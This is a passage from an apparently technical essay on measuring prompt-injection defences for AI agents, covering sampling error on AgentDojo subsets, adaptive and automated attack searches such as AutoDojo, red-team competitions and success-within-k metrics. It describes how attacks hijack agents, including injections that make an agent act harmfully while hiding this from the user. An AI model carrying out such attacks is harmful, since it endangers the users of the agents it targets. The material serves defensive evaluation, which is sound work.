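How well a subset's score predicts the full benchmark score is a separate question from how well either score predicts results against new attacks. If the tester chooses the subset's cases at random, the tester can use statistics to answer the first question precisely.

The usual standard error has to be adjusted because the benchmark is finite. A subset of 949 cases would be the whole benchmark, so its sampling error would be zero. For n cases drawn from N, the standard error is

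√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

The second factor is the finite-population correction. Suppose a defence has an ASR of 10% on all of AgentDojo and a tester draws 95 of the 949 cases. The first factor is 3.08 percentage points and the second is 0.949, which gives a standard error of 2.92 points and a 95% range of ±5.7 points. The tester will usually see between 4 and 15 successful attacks, which is an ASR of 4% to 16%.

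| Cases drawn at random | Range around a full score of 10% | Range without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | ±5.7 points | ±6.0 points |
| 240 | ±3.3 points | ±3.8 points |
| 475 | ±1.9 points | ±2.7 points |
| 949 | 0 | ±1.9 points |

The correction makes little difference when a test runs a tenth of the benchmark but a large difference when it runs half. It applies only to predictions about these 949 cases. Generalising to other cases of the same kind requires the figures in the last column, and even those are too optimistic because the 949 cases share 35 injection tasks.

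Shared injection tasks make a small test less reliable for predicting the full score if testers draw cases in blocks, but not if they draw each case separately. Similarly, Qiu's scores varied more when the programming tasks came from only a few projects. For some comparisons, *Learning to Inject* uses a block of 80 cases, combining five user tasks with four injection tasks in each suite. It calculates its Wilson intervals as if all 80 cases were independent, although they share only 16 injection tasks. *SecInfer* (2025), a defence paper, used two of Slack's five injection tasks, drawn at random. If those two were difficult for the attacker, adding more user tasks could not correct the score.

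### One suite instead of four

Many testers save money by running a single AgentDojo suite, but this can produce a much larger error than running a random subset. The table reuses the four suite rates given earlier for one run of GPT-4o without a defence. The pooled rate over all 949 cases is 23.3%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a different attack text in their main results and found a higher overall ASR of 57.7%, so the table shows how the mix of suites affects the rate and does not give a general rate for the model.

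| Cases run | Number of cases | ASR | Difference from the pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace only | 560 | 11.6% | −11.7 points |
| Travel only | 140 | 26.9% | +3.6 points |
| Banking only | 144 | 37.7% | +14.4 points |
| Slack only | 105 | 60.6% | +37.3 points |
| Random subset | 95 | Varies | Usually within ±8.1 points |

The random subset's score would usually be closer to the pooled score than Workspace's is, even though Workspace has almost six times as many cases, because Workspace's mix of cases doesn't represent the pooled set.

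Testers can improve on the random subset by stratifying it, or drawing from each suite in proportion to its size. For 95 cases, that gives 56 from Workspace, 14 each from Banking and Travel, and 11 from Slack. With the suite rates in the table, the range narrows from ±8.1 to ±7.4 points. The gain is modest because most of the variation is between cases in the same suite, but stratifying needs no extra cases and guarantees that every suite is included.

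Taking equal numbers from each suite brings the overall rate close to a plain average of the suite rates. He and colleagues did this in their main tests of fixed attacks, which used 420 AgentDojo cases, 105 from each of the four suites. Their sample included every Slack case but fewer than one in five Workspace cases. With the suite rates in the table, this design would give an overall rate of about 34% instead of 23%. To estimate the pooled score from such a sample, testers need to multiply each suite's rate by its share of the full benchmark and add the results.

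*Learning to Inject* shows the same problem with two automated attacks. One uses a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, and the other changes the text at random and keeps the best version. For several models, the paper reports the ASR both on Banking and on the full benchmark.

| Model | Attack | ASR on Banking | ASR on all 949 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Trained model | 36.6% | 11.5% |
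| GPT-4.1-nano | Trained model | 97.7% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Random changes | 89.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random changes | 56.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Random changes | 16.0% | 4.8% |

Banking gave a higher ASR than the full set in every comparison, by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.3. The paper's main results cover all 949 cases for three models but only the 144 Banking cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because of the cost. On Banking, the trained attack's ASR is 36.6% for GPT-5-nano, almost three times Claude's 12.6%. The two models look about equally vulnerable in the main results because GPT-5-nano's rate there, 11.5%, is for all 949 cases.

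An even smaller test in the same paper used eight cases, two from each suite. RL-Hammer, an attack whose training cases all came from Banking, had an ASR of 25% against GPT-5-nano, with a standard deviation of zero over three runs. It succeeded on both Banking cases in every run and on none of the other six cases. Repeating the runs made the result look precise but did not measure how much it depended on the choice of cases.

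### Which cases a published rate covers

Readers can often tell from the reported rates whether a paper pools its cases or averages over suites. In *Learning to Inject*, the rates for all six standard attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 949 cases. For example, 23.60% is 224 out of 949. Fewer than one in ten percentages with two decimal places match a whole number in this way, so the paper almost certainly pools its cases. *RAISED* (2026), another defence paper, also gives every AgentDojo case equal weight and describes this as the benchmark's official convention. Bhagwatkar and colleagues use a plain average over suites, so their overall rates are not directly comparable with those in the other two papers.

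For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper gives 144 as the number of cases for both the standard attacks and the trained attack, but the same arithmetic shows that the reported rates don't fit that number. Four of the six standard attacks succeeded at least once, with rates of 1.05%, 1.16%, 3.37% and 5.69%. With 144 cases, each rate would be a multiple of about 0.69%, and none of these is. They match 10, 11, 32 and 54 successes out of 949, while the trained attack's 12.59% matches 18 out of 143. The standard attacks therefore seem to have been run on the whole benchmark and the trained attack on Banking alone.

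This affects how much we can conclude from the two remaining rates, both 0%. The paper's upper limit of 2.6% is right for 144 cases, but for 949 it would be 0.4%. This also means the published rates of 12.59% for the trained attack and 5.69% for the best standard attack probably come from different sets of cases. The paper's paired test may still be sound if it used only the cases that both attacks faced.

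*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) recommends that researchers state the denominator and success condition with every rate. Here, a count next to each percentage would have resolved the question.

### Subsets chosen to represent the whole

Researchers can choose the cases they expect to be most informative instead of drawing them at random. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) cites several such methods for general benchmarks. The best known is tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). It uses many earlier models' results on the full benchmark to choose a small set of questions meant to represent the rest. It also uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. When a new model answers the chosen questions, the method estimates the model's ability and predicts its score on the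 rest.

Later tests found that the advantage over random selection holds only for very small subsets. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark before a subset ranks them correctly fairly consistently. With ten questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, the gap had to be 12.5 percentage points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random selection. With 500 questions, it was two points for both. Even ten well-chosen questions therefore cannot separate most competing models.

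*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared the errors of tinyBenchmarks and random selection at several subset sizes and often found them close. In the comparison least favourable to tinyBenchmarks, its error stayed between 5.7 and 7.2 as the subset grew, while the error of random selection fell from 2.8 to 0.4. Errors due to chance would shrink with larger subsets, so the tinyBenchmarks error probably comes from the method's assumptions about how models behave.

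Those assumptions are particularly doubtful for defences against prompt injection. A chosen subset works if new systems succeed and fail on the same cases as old ones, but a new kind of defence may fail on different cases. For example, AgentDojo's tool filter is weak mainly where the attacker needs only the same tools as the user. A subset chosen using results from specially trained models might not include enough of those cases.

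No published study seems to have compared a subset with the full benchmark using the same injection defences and attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) comes fairly close, with 13 models on all four AgentDojo suites, but it examines whether comparisons between models hold under different test conditions. Anyone with complete results for several defences could do this study without new runs, by drawing thousands of subsets from the stored results and counting how many give the correct ranking of the defences.

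### Forty weak spots

PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, used a subset chosen for a different purpose, to study which injections are best for training a model to resist attacks. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice cases from a separate benchmark. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training either copy. They repeated the experiment with a second model and a second training method.

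Two of the three attacks search for a working injection, making about 250 attempts per case. Running both on the 420 AgentDojo cases could take 209,160 runs for each defended model, so He and colleagues used 40 cases, ten from each suite. The table shows the number of successes out of 40 for whichever attack did best. The last column is for a third attack tool of their own, which gets an extra reward for finding new techniques.

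| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation of correct behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |

He and colleagues point out that PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. They suggest that both tools mostly reworded a few techniques, so the extra injections taught the model little. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports the first result as 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11 and warns that the test is small.

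Both models faced the same 40 cases, so McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the results differ, would be appropriate for comparing 19 with 11 if both counts came from the same attack. Its result depends on how many cases succeeded against both models, which the paper does not report.

| Attack succeeded against both | Only against the PISmith-trained model | Only against the RL-Hammer-trained model | p-value |
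|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 11 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 19 | 11 | 0.20 |

The p-value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.20. It is below 0.05 only if at least nine of the 11 cases also succeeded against the other model. Without results for each case, readers cannot tell whether the difference is significant. Each count is also the highest from three attacks, so the two counts may come from different attacks, in which case this test would not apply.

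The other three comparisons add very little evidence because their counts differ by only one or two cases. Even with complete overlap, a difference of two gives a p-value of 0.5. If the two collections were equally good and ties were impossible, PISmith's would do worse in at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time. The experiment shows that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but it is only weak evidence that PISmith's collection is generally worse.

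Forty cases can be enough when the difference is larger. He and colleagues also compared their complete defence, PIPETTE, with SecOPD, the training method of Peng and colleagues, on a model with 27 billion parameters. The stronger search attack succeeded in 12 of the 40 cases against SecOPD and in two against PIPETTE. The p-value is between 0.002 and 0.013, depending on how many cases the attack succeeded in against both defences, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in these 40 cases.

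The 40 cases are hard to generalise from because He and colleagues chose ones where fixed attacks had already succeeded against undefended Qwen3-4B. They describe the result as a stress test and say that it does not estimate the rate over all 420 cases. The selection also followed the benchmark's numbering, so the 40 cases cover only 17 of the 35 injection tasks, and all ten Slack cases use the same one.

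A case that exposes a weakness in one model may not do so in another. Against undefended Llama 3.1 8B, the best fixed attack succeeded in 30.5% of the 420 cases, while the stronger search succeeded in only 17.5% of the 40 supposedly weak cases. The search may have been poor, since it used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections. Either way, the 40 cases tested Llama less severely than they tested Qwen3-4B.

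The complete defence looks much stronger in the wider AgentDojo test. Five fixed attacks on the 420 cases succeeded ten times in 2,100 runs against the defended Qwen3-4B, an average ASR of 0.48%. On the 40 weak spots, the search attacks succeeded in up to 10% of cases across the three other models tested. The two figures don't contradict each other, because both the cases and the attacks were different. Neither figure estimates how often a search attack would succeed on the whole benchmark.

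### Why more cases do not predict new attacks

The error in using a subset to predict the ASR of a new attack has two parts:

total error = (subset score − full score) + (full score − score with the new attack)

Adding cases shrinks the sampling error towards zero. It doesn't reduce the error from applying the benchmark result to a new attack, which depends on how much that attack differs from the ones in the benchmark.

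Results from Peng and colleagues show how large the second part can be. On SEP, a benchmark with about 9,100 cases, fixed attacks had an ASR of 28.9% against a model trained with the Meta-SecAlign method. The trained attacker described earlier, with up to ten attempts per case, reached 94.0% on 1,024 of those cases. A random subset of 95 cases would have estimated the fixed-attack rate to within about nine points. Running all 9,100 would have removed that sampling error, but the fixed-attack rate would still have been 65 points below the trained attacker's.

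The full benchmark is still worth running because it gives more precise comparisons on known attacks and can reveal rare failures and differences between suites.

### A staged evaluation

Developers can save most of the cost of repeated testing by running the full evaluation only on defences that pass shorter tests. The cases for the final stage have to be new in more than name. A random subset of 95 AgentDojo cases would include about 32 of the 35 injection tasks, so a developer who tuned a defence on it would have seen nearly every attacker's goal in the benchmark. It is better to set aside whole injection tasks before any tuning, as in this example:

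1. **Divide the benchmark.** Assign ten injection tasks to development: three each from Workspace and Banking, and two each from Travel and Slack. Together with their user tasks, they form 250 cases. The other 25 injection tasks, with 699 cases, stay unused until the end.

2. **Run the smoke test.** Use a few development cases to check the injections, the judge and the defence, and read the records. The result is pass or fail, and nobody should publish an ASR from it.

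3. **Run a fixed subset.** Draw 95 development cases once, in proportion to the sizes of the suites, and use the same list for every version of the defence. This allows paired comparisons. All 97 user tasks can also run without attacks, since that costs little and measures utility much better than a handful of tasks would.

4. **Apply a rule set in advance.** For example, a version might go on to the final stage only if at most nine of the 95 attacks succeed and the agent keeps at least 90% of its undefended utility. If the cases are independent, the ASR part of the rule works as follows:

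| True ASR | Chance of at most nine successes in 95 cases |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 15% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.5% |

The rule reliably keeps good defences and drops poor ones, but its decisions are close to chance for those with a true ASR near 10%. Developers can stop a run at the tenth success, because the remaining cases can't change the decision. Stopping whenever the score looks good, however, can make a defence look safer than it is. If the true ASR is 10%, a developer who tries up to five batches of 20 cases has a 48% chance of finding one with no successful attacks.

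5. **Run the unused cases once.** Fix the defence, its settings and the judge, then run all 699 cases. The report should give the number of successes and cases for each suite, the results for each case, and the number of versions tried during development. The confidence interval should reflect the 25 injection tasks. Even if none of the 699 attacks succeeds, the cautious upper bound on the ASR for new injection tasks of the same kind is 11.3%, the bound for 0 successes out of 25.

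## Tests against attackers who respond to the defence

The upper bound of 11.3% in the staged evaluation applies to new injection tasks of the same kind as the 25 tested. Similarly, every confidence interval so far holds only if new attacks are drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones. Attackers, however, try different attacks and reuse the ones that work.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

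A fixed test estimates an average. If attack i succeeds with probability pᵢ and makes up a share wᵢ of the test population, the test estimates

average ASR = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

An attacker who can find out which attacks work gets close to the largest pᵢ instead. In the first section's example, ten of 1,000 instructions beat a defence, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. If 1% of all such instructions always work and the rest never do, that interval contains the true rate. But an attacker who tries them one by one has a 95% chance of finding a working one within 299 tries. Testing a million instructions would narrow the interval around 1% without reducing that chance.

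The attacker can also write something that the test population doesn't contain. The interval then doesn't apply at all.

A test with an adaptive attack measures how far one attacker got with a certain amount of access and effort. Any success shows that the defence can fail. A low adaptive ASR is weaker evidence of security than a high one is of vulnerability, because a better attacker might still succeed.

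### Published defences under revised attacks

Jia and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, the two training methods from the first section, with a hand-written attack and an automated one. They then revised both attacks to account for how the defences work. The scores run from 0 to 1. MMLU-PI is a set of multiple-choice questions they built for these tests.

| Defence | Benchmark | Hand-written | Hand-written, revised | Automated | Automated, revised |
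|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | MMLU-PI | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | MMLU-PI | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| SecAlign | MMLU-PI | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Most of the increase comes from switching to the automated attack, which searches for text that works on each case. Revising that attack for the defence adds less, and the evidence for this further increase is weaker. The automated attacks are slow, so Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 cases from the first benchmark and 25 from the second. On MMLU-PI, the attack success rate against SecAlign rose from 0.72 to 0.88, or from 18 of 25 cases to 22. Even if the revised attack succeeded in all of the original 18 cases, McNemar's test would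 give a p-value of 0.125.

The revised hand-written attack did slightly worse than the original against SecAlign, and much worse against the undefended model. Jia and colleagues suggest that its greater length confused the model. A developer who tried only this attack could truthfully have written that SecAlign withstands an adaptive attack. An adaptive attack can therefore be weak, so testers should also run it on the undefended model.

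The change was greatest for Attention Tracker, the detector that ranked documents almost perfectly. Its false negative rate rose from 0% to 96% on Open-Prompt-Injection and from 69% to 100% on MMLU-PI. Every sample that got past the detector also made the model give the attacker's answer. Twenty-five cases are plenty here, because if all 25 attacks succeed, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 89%. However, the attack used the detector's internal score and the model's weights, which an outsider may not have.

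Some defences fail even against attacks that haven't been adapted to them. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to prioritise the developer's instructions over text from other sources, yet the ordinary hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it on the two benchmarks. It makes sense to run known attacks first because they take almost no effort.

### From 11% to 81%

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had people develop attacks against an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, 2025). That model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor did.

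Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks, then tested them on held-out user tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack environments, although the red teamers had not designed them for those environments.

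Holding out user tasks matters because an attack tuned to one request might fail on another, and a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. The 81% success rate shows that the new attacks did not depend on particular requests. CAISI does not describe holding out any injection tasks, so the Workspace result is weaker evidence of how well the attacks would work with a new goal.

The published account gives the two rates but not the number of cases. This hardly matters for a gap of 70 points. Even if the held-out set had produced only 20 independent results, with two successes for the old attack and 16 for the new one, the p-value would be at most 0.13%. But anyone comparing the 81% with another model's 75% would need the number of cases.

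### AutoDojo

Red teams are expensive, and another laboratory can't repeat exactly what one did. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automate the work. Their program takes existing attacks as a starting point and improves them in rounds:

1. A language model reads the best attempts so far, with the number of successes for each.
2. It suggests why some did better than others and writes one new injection.
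3. The program puts the injection into content that the defended agent will read, and runs every user task that reads this content.
4. It counts the successes and adds the result to the list.

After six rounds, the program returns the best new injection. The attacking model receives only the success counts. Its input doesn't include which defence is running or what the user will ask, so one injection has to work for several users.

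Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models on AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites, which together have 389 cases. They also ran nine of the defences with two of the models on three suites from a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o mini. "Static" is AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Defence | Method | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Benign utility |
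|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the agent before each tool output | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers around tool outputs | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Deletes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
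| DataFilter | Rewrites tool outputs without injections | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by rules | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where data came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values from outside content | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard's results show that a defence can block a static attack in every test case and still be vulnerable to an adaptive one. AgentDojo's standard static attack failed in all 389 cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.8% on its ASR if the cases are independent. The adaptive attack then succeeded in 109 of the same 389 cases. The bound was reasonable for the standard attack but did not apply to the adaptive one. Ranked by ASR, PIGuard drops from joint first of the ten defences to sixth.

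Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer followed the same pattern when they replaced AgentDojo's standard attacks with stronger ones of their own.

In several rows the adaptive ASR is lower than the static ASR because the program must return a new injection, even if an old one works better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide. Even that figure is too low if different attacks work best for different goals.

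Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up better than those that look for suspicious text. Two details weaken the comparison a little. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful. To save money, Ma and colleagues also ran Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper helper model during the search than in the final test. This meant the attacks were tuned to slightly different defences from those in the final test, and they describe the resulting rates as lower bounds.

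The gap between static and adaptive results was smaller on other models. PIGuard's adaptive ASR was 10.5% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% with GPT-5.4 mini and 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of only 0.3% against static attacks and 1.8% against adaptive ones, so almost any defence added to it would look effective.

The paper gives no confidence intervals and says it treats only large gaps as findings. Yet it cites DRIFT's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 as an example of ASR more than doubling. That is a rise from one successful attack to six in 389 cases, with a p-value of at least 6.3%. The cases also share 21 injection tasks, which makes small differences even less certain.

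When Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to outside content, the adaptive attack's success rate varied widely. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything, 31.1% where the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 54.2% where the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. The last group contains only four user tasks, and one of the AgentDyn suites did not show this increase. Still, a suite of precise requests could make a filter look much stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

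These rates aren't comparable with scores on all of AgentDojo, because Ma and colleagues left out Workspace, where attacks succeed least often. They excluded it after early runs in which the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. They also seem to have scored the injections on the same user tasks used to develop them. CAISI's held-out design would show how much of the success carries over to new ones.

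### The attacker's access and budget

Developers can fairly object that almost any defence fails against an attacker with unlimited knowledge and time. So an adaptive ASR is hard to interpret unless the testers state what the attacker knew and saw after each attempt, and how many attempts they allowed.

Ma and colleagues varied these conditions for PIGuard on GPT-4o mini:

| Conditions | ASR |
|---|---|
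| Standard: six rounds, success counts only | 28.0% |
| Two rounds | 26.0% |
| Twelve rounds | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash writes the injections | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro writes the injections | 24.9% |
| Attacker also sees the detector's scores and why attempts failed | 23.4% |

Extra rounds helped mainly on the Travel suite. The last row shows a surprising drop in the attack's success when the attacker had more information. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the best possible attack can't become weaker, and the drop must come from the search method or from chance. Ma and colleagues think that the attacking model concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote injections that the agent then didn't follow. The results of an automated attack therefore depend on the skill of the attack as well as the strength of the defence.

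Run budgets also affect comparisons between attacks. When Ma and colleagues gave four earlier automated attacks the same number of runs as their own, the best of the four reached 18.1% against PIGuard. Two of the four train an attacking model and normally use far more runs. With their published budgets, both improved against nearly every defence, but AutoDojo's attack was still the strongest against eight defences.

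*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme. Its attackers knew each defence in full, had ample computing power and could use human red teamers. According to Ma and colleagues, these attackers succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the prompt-based and filter-based defences, but none of the defences tested restricted the agent's actions.

Ma and colleagues think such tests show whether a defence can be broken in principle, while their own comes closer to showing what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Which matters more depends on the product. If anyone can download the defence, attackers can practise on a private copy for as long as they like, and a test with six rounds is too lenient. If the defence runs only on a company's servers and the company blocks accounts after repeated failures, a test that limits the attacker's attempts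 is more realistic.

### No leaks in 15,000 attempts

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 adaptive attacks on a defence. Applying the 3 ÷ n rule to this result would give a meaningless upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate.

The experiment used direct injection. An attacking model chatted with another model and tried to extract three secrets from its hidden instructions. Each round had ten attacks, and from the second round on, many were variations on the best earlier ones. The successful defence was an output filter, a program that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran the filter alone three times and with other defences three times, for 500 rounds each.

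The 3 ÷ n rule fails for three reasons:

- **The attempts aren't independent.** Attacks in one run build on each other, so a run that starts badly may stay in an unpromising area for hundreds of rounds. If the question is whether a new 500-round search would succeed, there are only six observations. The upper bound for 0 out of 6 is 39%.
- **The attacker had little to learn from.** The search improves attacks that score above zero, and none did. The attacker could still study the replies, but it had no partial successes to build on.
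- **The filter and the judge use nearly the same rule.** Both look for exact text from the hidden instructions. If a secret got out in an altered form, the filter would miss it and the judge would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A zero was therefore likely however many attacks they ran.

The number 15,000 is unclear, since six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000. It may be the total for each of the two set-ups. A more informative test would have people, or a judge that works differently from the filter, read a sample of the replies that got through.

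The results for the other defences show why attempts are the wrong unit. The first 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, did not extract all three secrets from any of the five defences below. Deep and colleagues then continued the search.

| Defence | Round in which the search reached a critical leak | Approximate number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 | 490 |
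| Markers around user input | 84 | 840 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 | 2,770 |

The last defence had one critical leak in about 2,770 attacks, a rate of 0.04%. Because the attacker needed only one leak, the number of attempts before the first success is a more useful measure than the rate per attack. Testers can estimate that number only by repeating the whole search. The table appears to show one search per defence, so the difference between 247 and 277 rounds could easily be chance.

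Deep and colleagues also compared three undefended models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so the results don't show whether Claude is harder to attack or a less effective attacker. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing of this kind and which the paper recommends.

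### How competitions become benchmarks

Competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas, so the results depend less on any one search method. LLMail-Inject, a public competition that produced 208,095 distinct attack texts, ran in two phases, and the organisers hardened the defences between them. Texts from the first phase are adaptive attacks on the original defences but static attacks on the hardened ones, so anyone who reuses the collection should keep the phases apart. A change in the success rate between phases is also hard to interpret, because the participants gained experience while the defences improved.

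The security company Gray Swan ran a competition that tested a larger range of models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

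The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. After seeing how the agent responded, they submitted 67,634 of the attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues calculate ASR over all attempts, and it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates depend on the participants' skill and persistence as well as on the models. Beginners' poor attempts lower the ASR, and experts raise it by reusing a good attack. The participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, which real attackers often wouldn't. The organisers also asked for the companies' additional filters to be switched off, so the results apply to the models rather than to finished products.

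CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are particularly useful for models that already resist known static attacks. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models in the competition. But once the organisers collect the successful attacks into a benchmark, every later model faces them as static attacks.

#### Choosing 2,679 attacks

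To build the benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. With 13 models and 41 scenarios, the maximum was 4,797 attacks. Some combinations had fewer than nine successes or none, and the final set has 2,679.

The limit of nine stops an easy target from dominating the set, but it doesn't make the attacks independent. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this catches only exact copies. They also applied it separately to each combination of model and scenario, so the same text, or one with a word changed, could enter the benchmark many times.

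Their own search for similar texts found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. A defence that recognised this one template would block all 63. Anyone calculating confidence intervals should therefore treat such a group as a cluster, and a developer who trains on some of its members should not test on the others.

#### Attacks that beat particular models

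The choice of attacks also favours some models over others. Each of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks succeeded against at least one of the 13 models, and far more came from attempts on weak models than on strong ones. Only 44 came from attempts on Claude Opus 4.5.

Attacks that beat strong models were much more effective on other models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark dominated by attacks on weak models can therefore give a strong model a very low ASR without testing it severely.

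There is an opposite bias against the models that supplied the attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 2.5% on the full set, or about 67 successful attacks. According to the paper, at least half of the attacks taken from each Claude model worked again on that model, which means at least 22 of the 44 taken from Claude Opus 4.5. At least about a third of its failures therefore came from the 1.6% of cases selected because it had failed them. Without those cases, its ASR would be at most about 1.7%. An equally secure new model would have a lower ASR than Claude Opus 4.5 because no cases were selected for its failures. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, scored 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of that gap is probably real, but some of it may come from the selection.

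Testers can reduce both biases by reporting ASR separately for attacks from each source model and excluding attacks taken from the model under test.

Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally worked on. Each attack needed only one recorded success to enter the benchmark, so an attack that works one time in ten can be included by chance. Running every candidate several times before including it would show which attacks are reliable.

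The organisers keep most of the attack texts private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. But they gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models. A company that trains its next model on those attacks can no longer treat the benchmark as held-out. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, which would provide fresh cases.

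### Success within k attempts

Language models can respond differently to the same text, and sending a second email costs an attacker almost nothing. Some developers therefore report success within k attempts, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts works. If every attempt on every target has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the rate is

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

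The formula gives too high a figure when targets differ in difficulty, as they usually do. CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five attack goals. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The rate was only 80% because some goals remained difficult however often CAISI tried.

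The Gray Swan results show the same effect on a larger scale. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and about 0.5% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 80% of scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 of the 37 did, or 35%. The model was safer in most scenarios than the average suggests and much less safe in a few. Still, the share of scenarios with at least one success gives a very different impression of the model from the share of attempts that succeeded.

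Testers who have run each attack n times can estimate the rate for any smaller k without assuming that all targets are alike. If an attack succeeded in c of its n runs, the chance that k runs drawn from them include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

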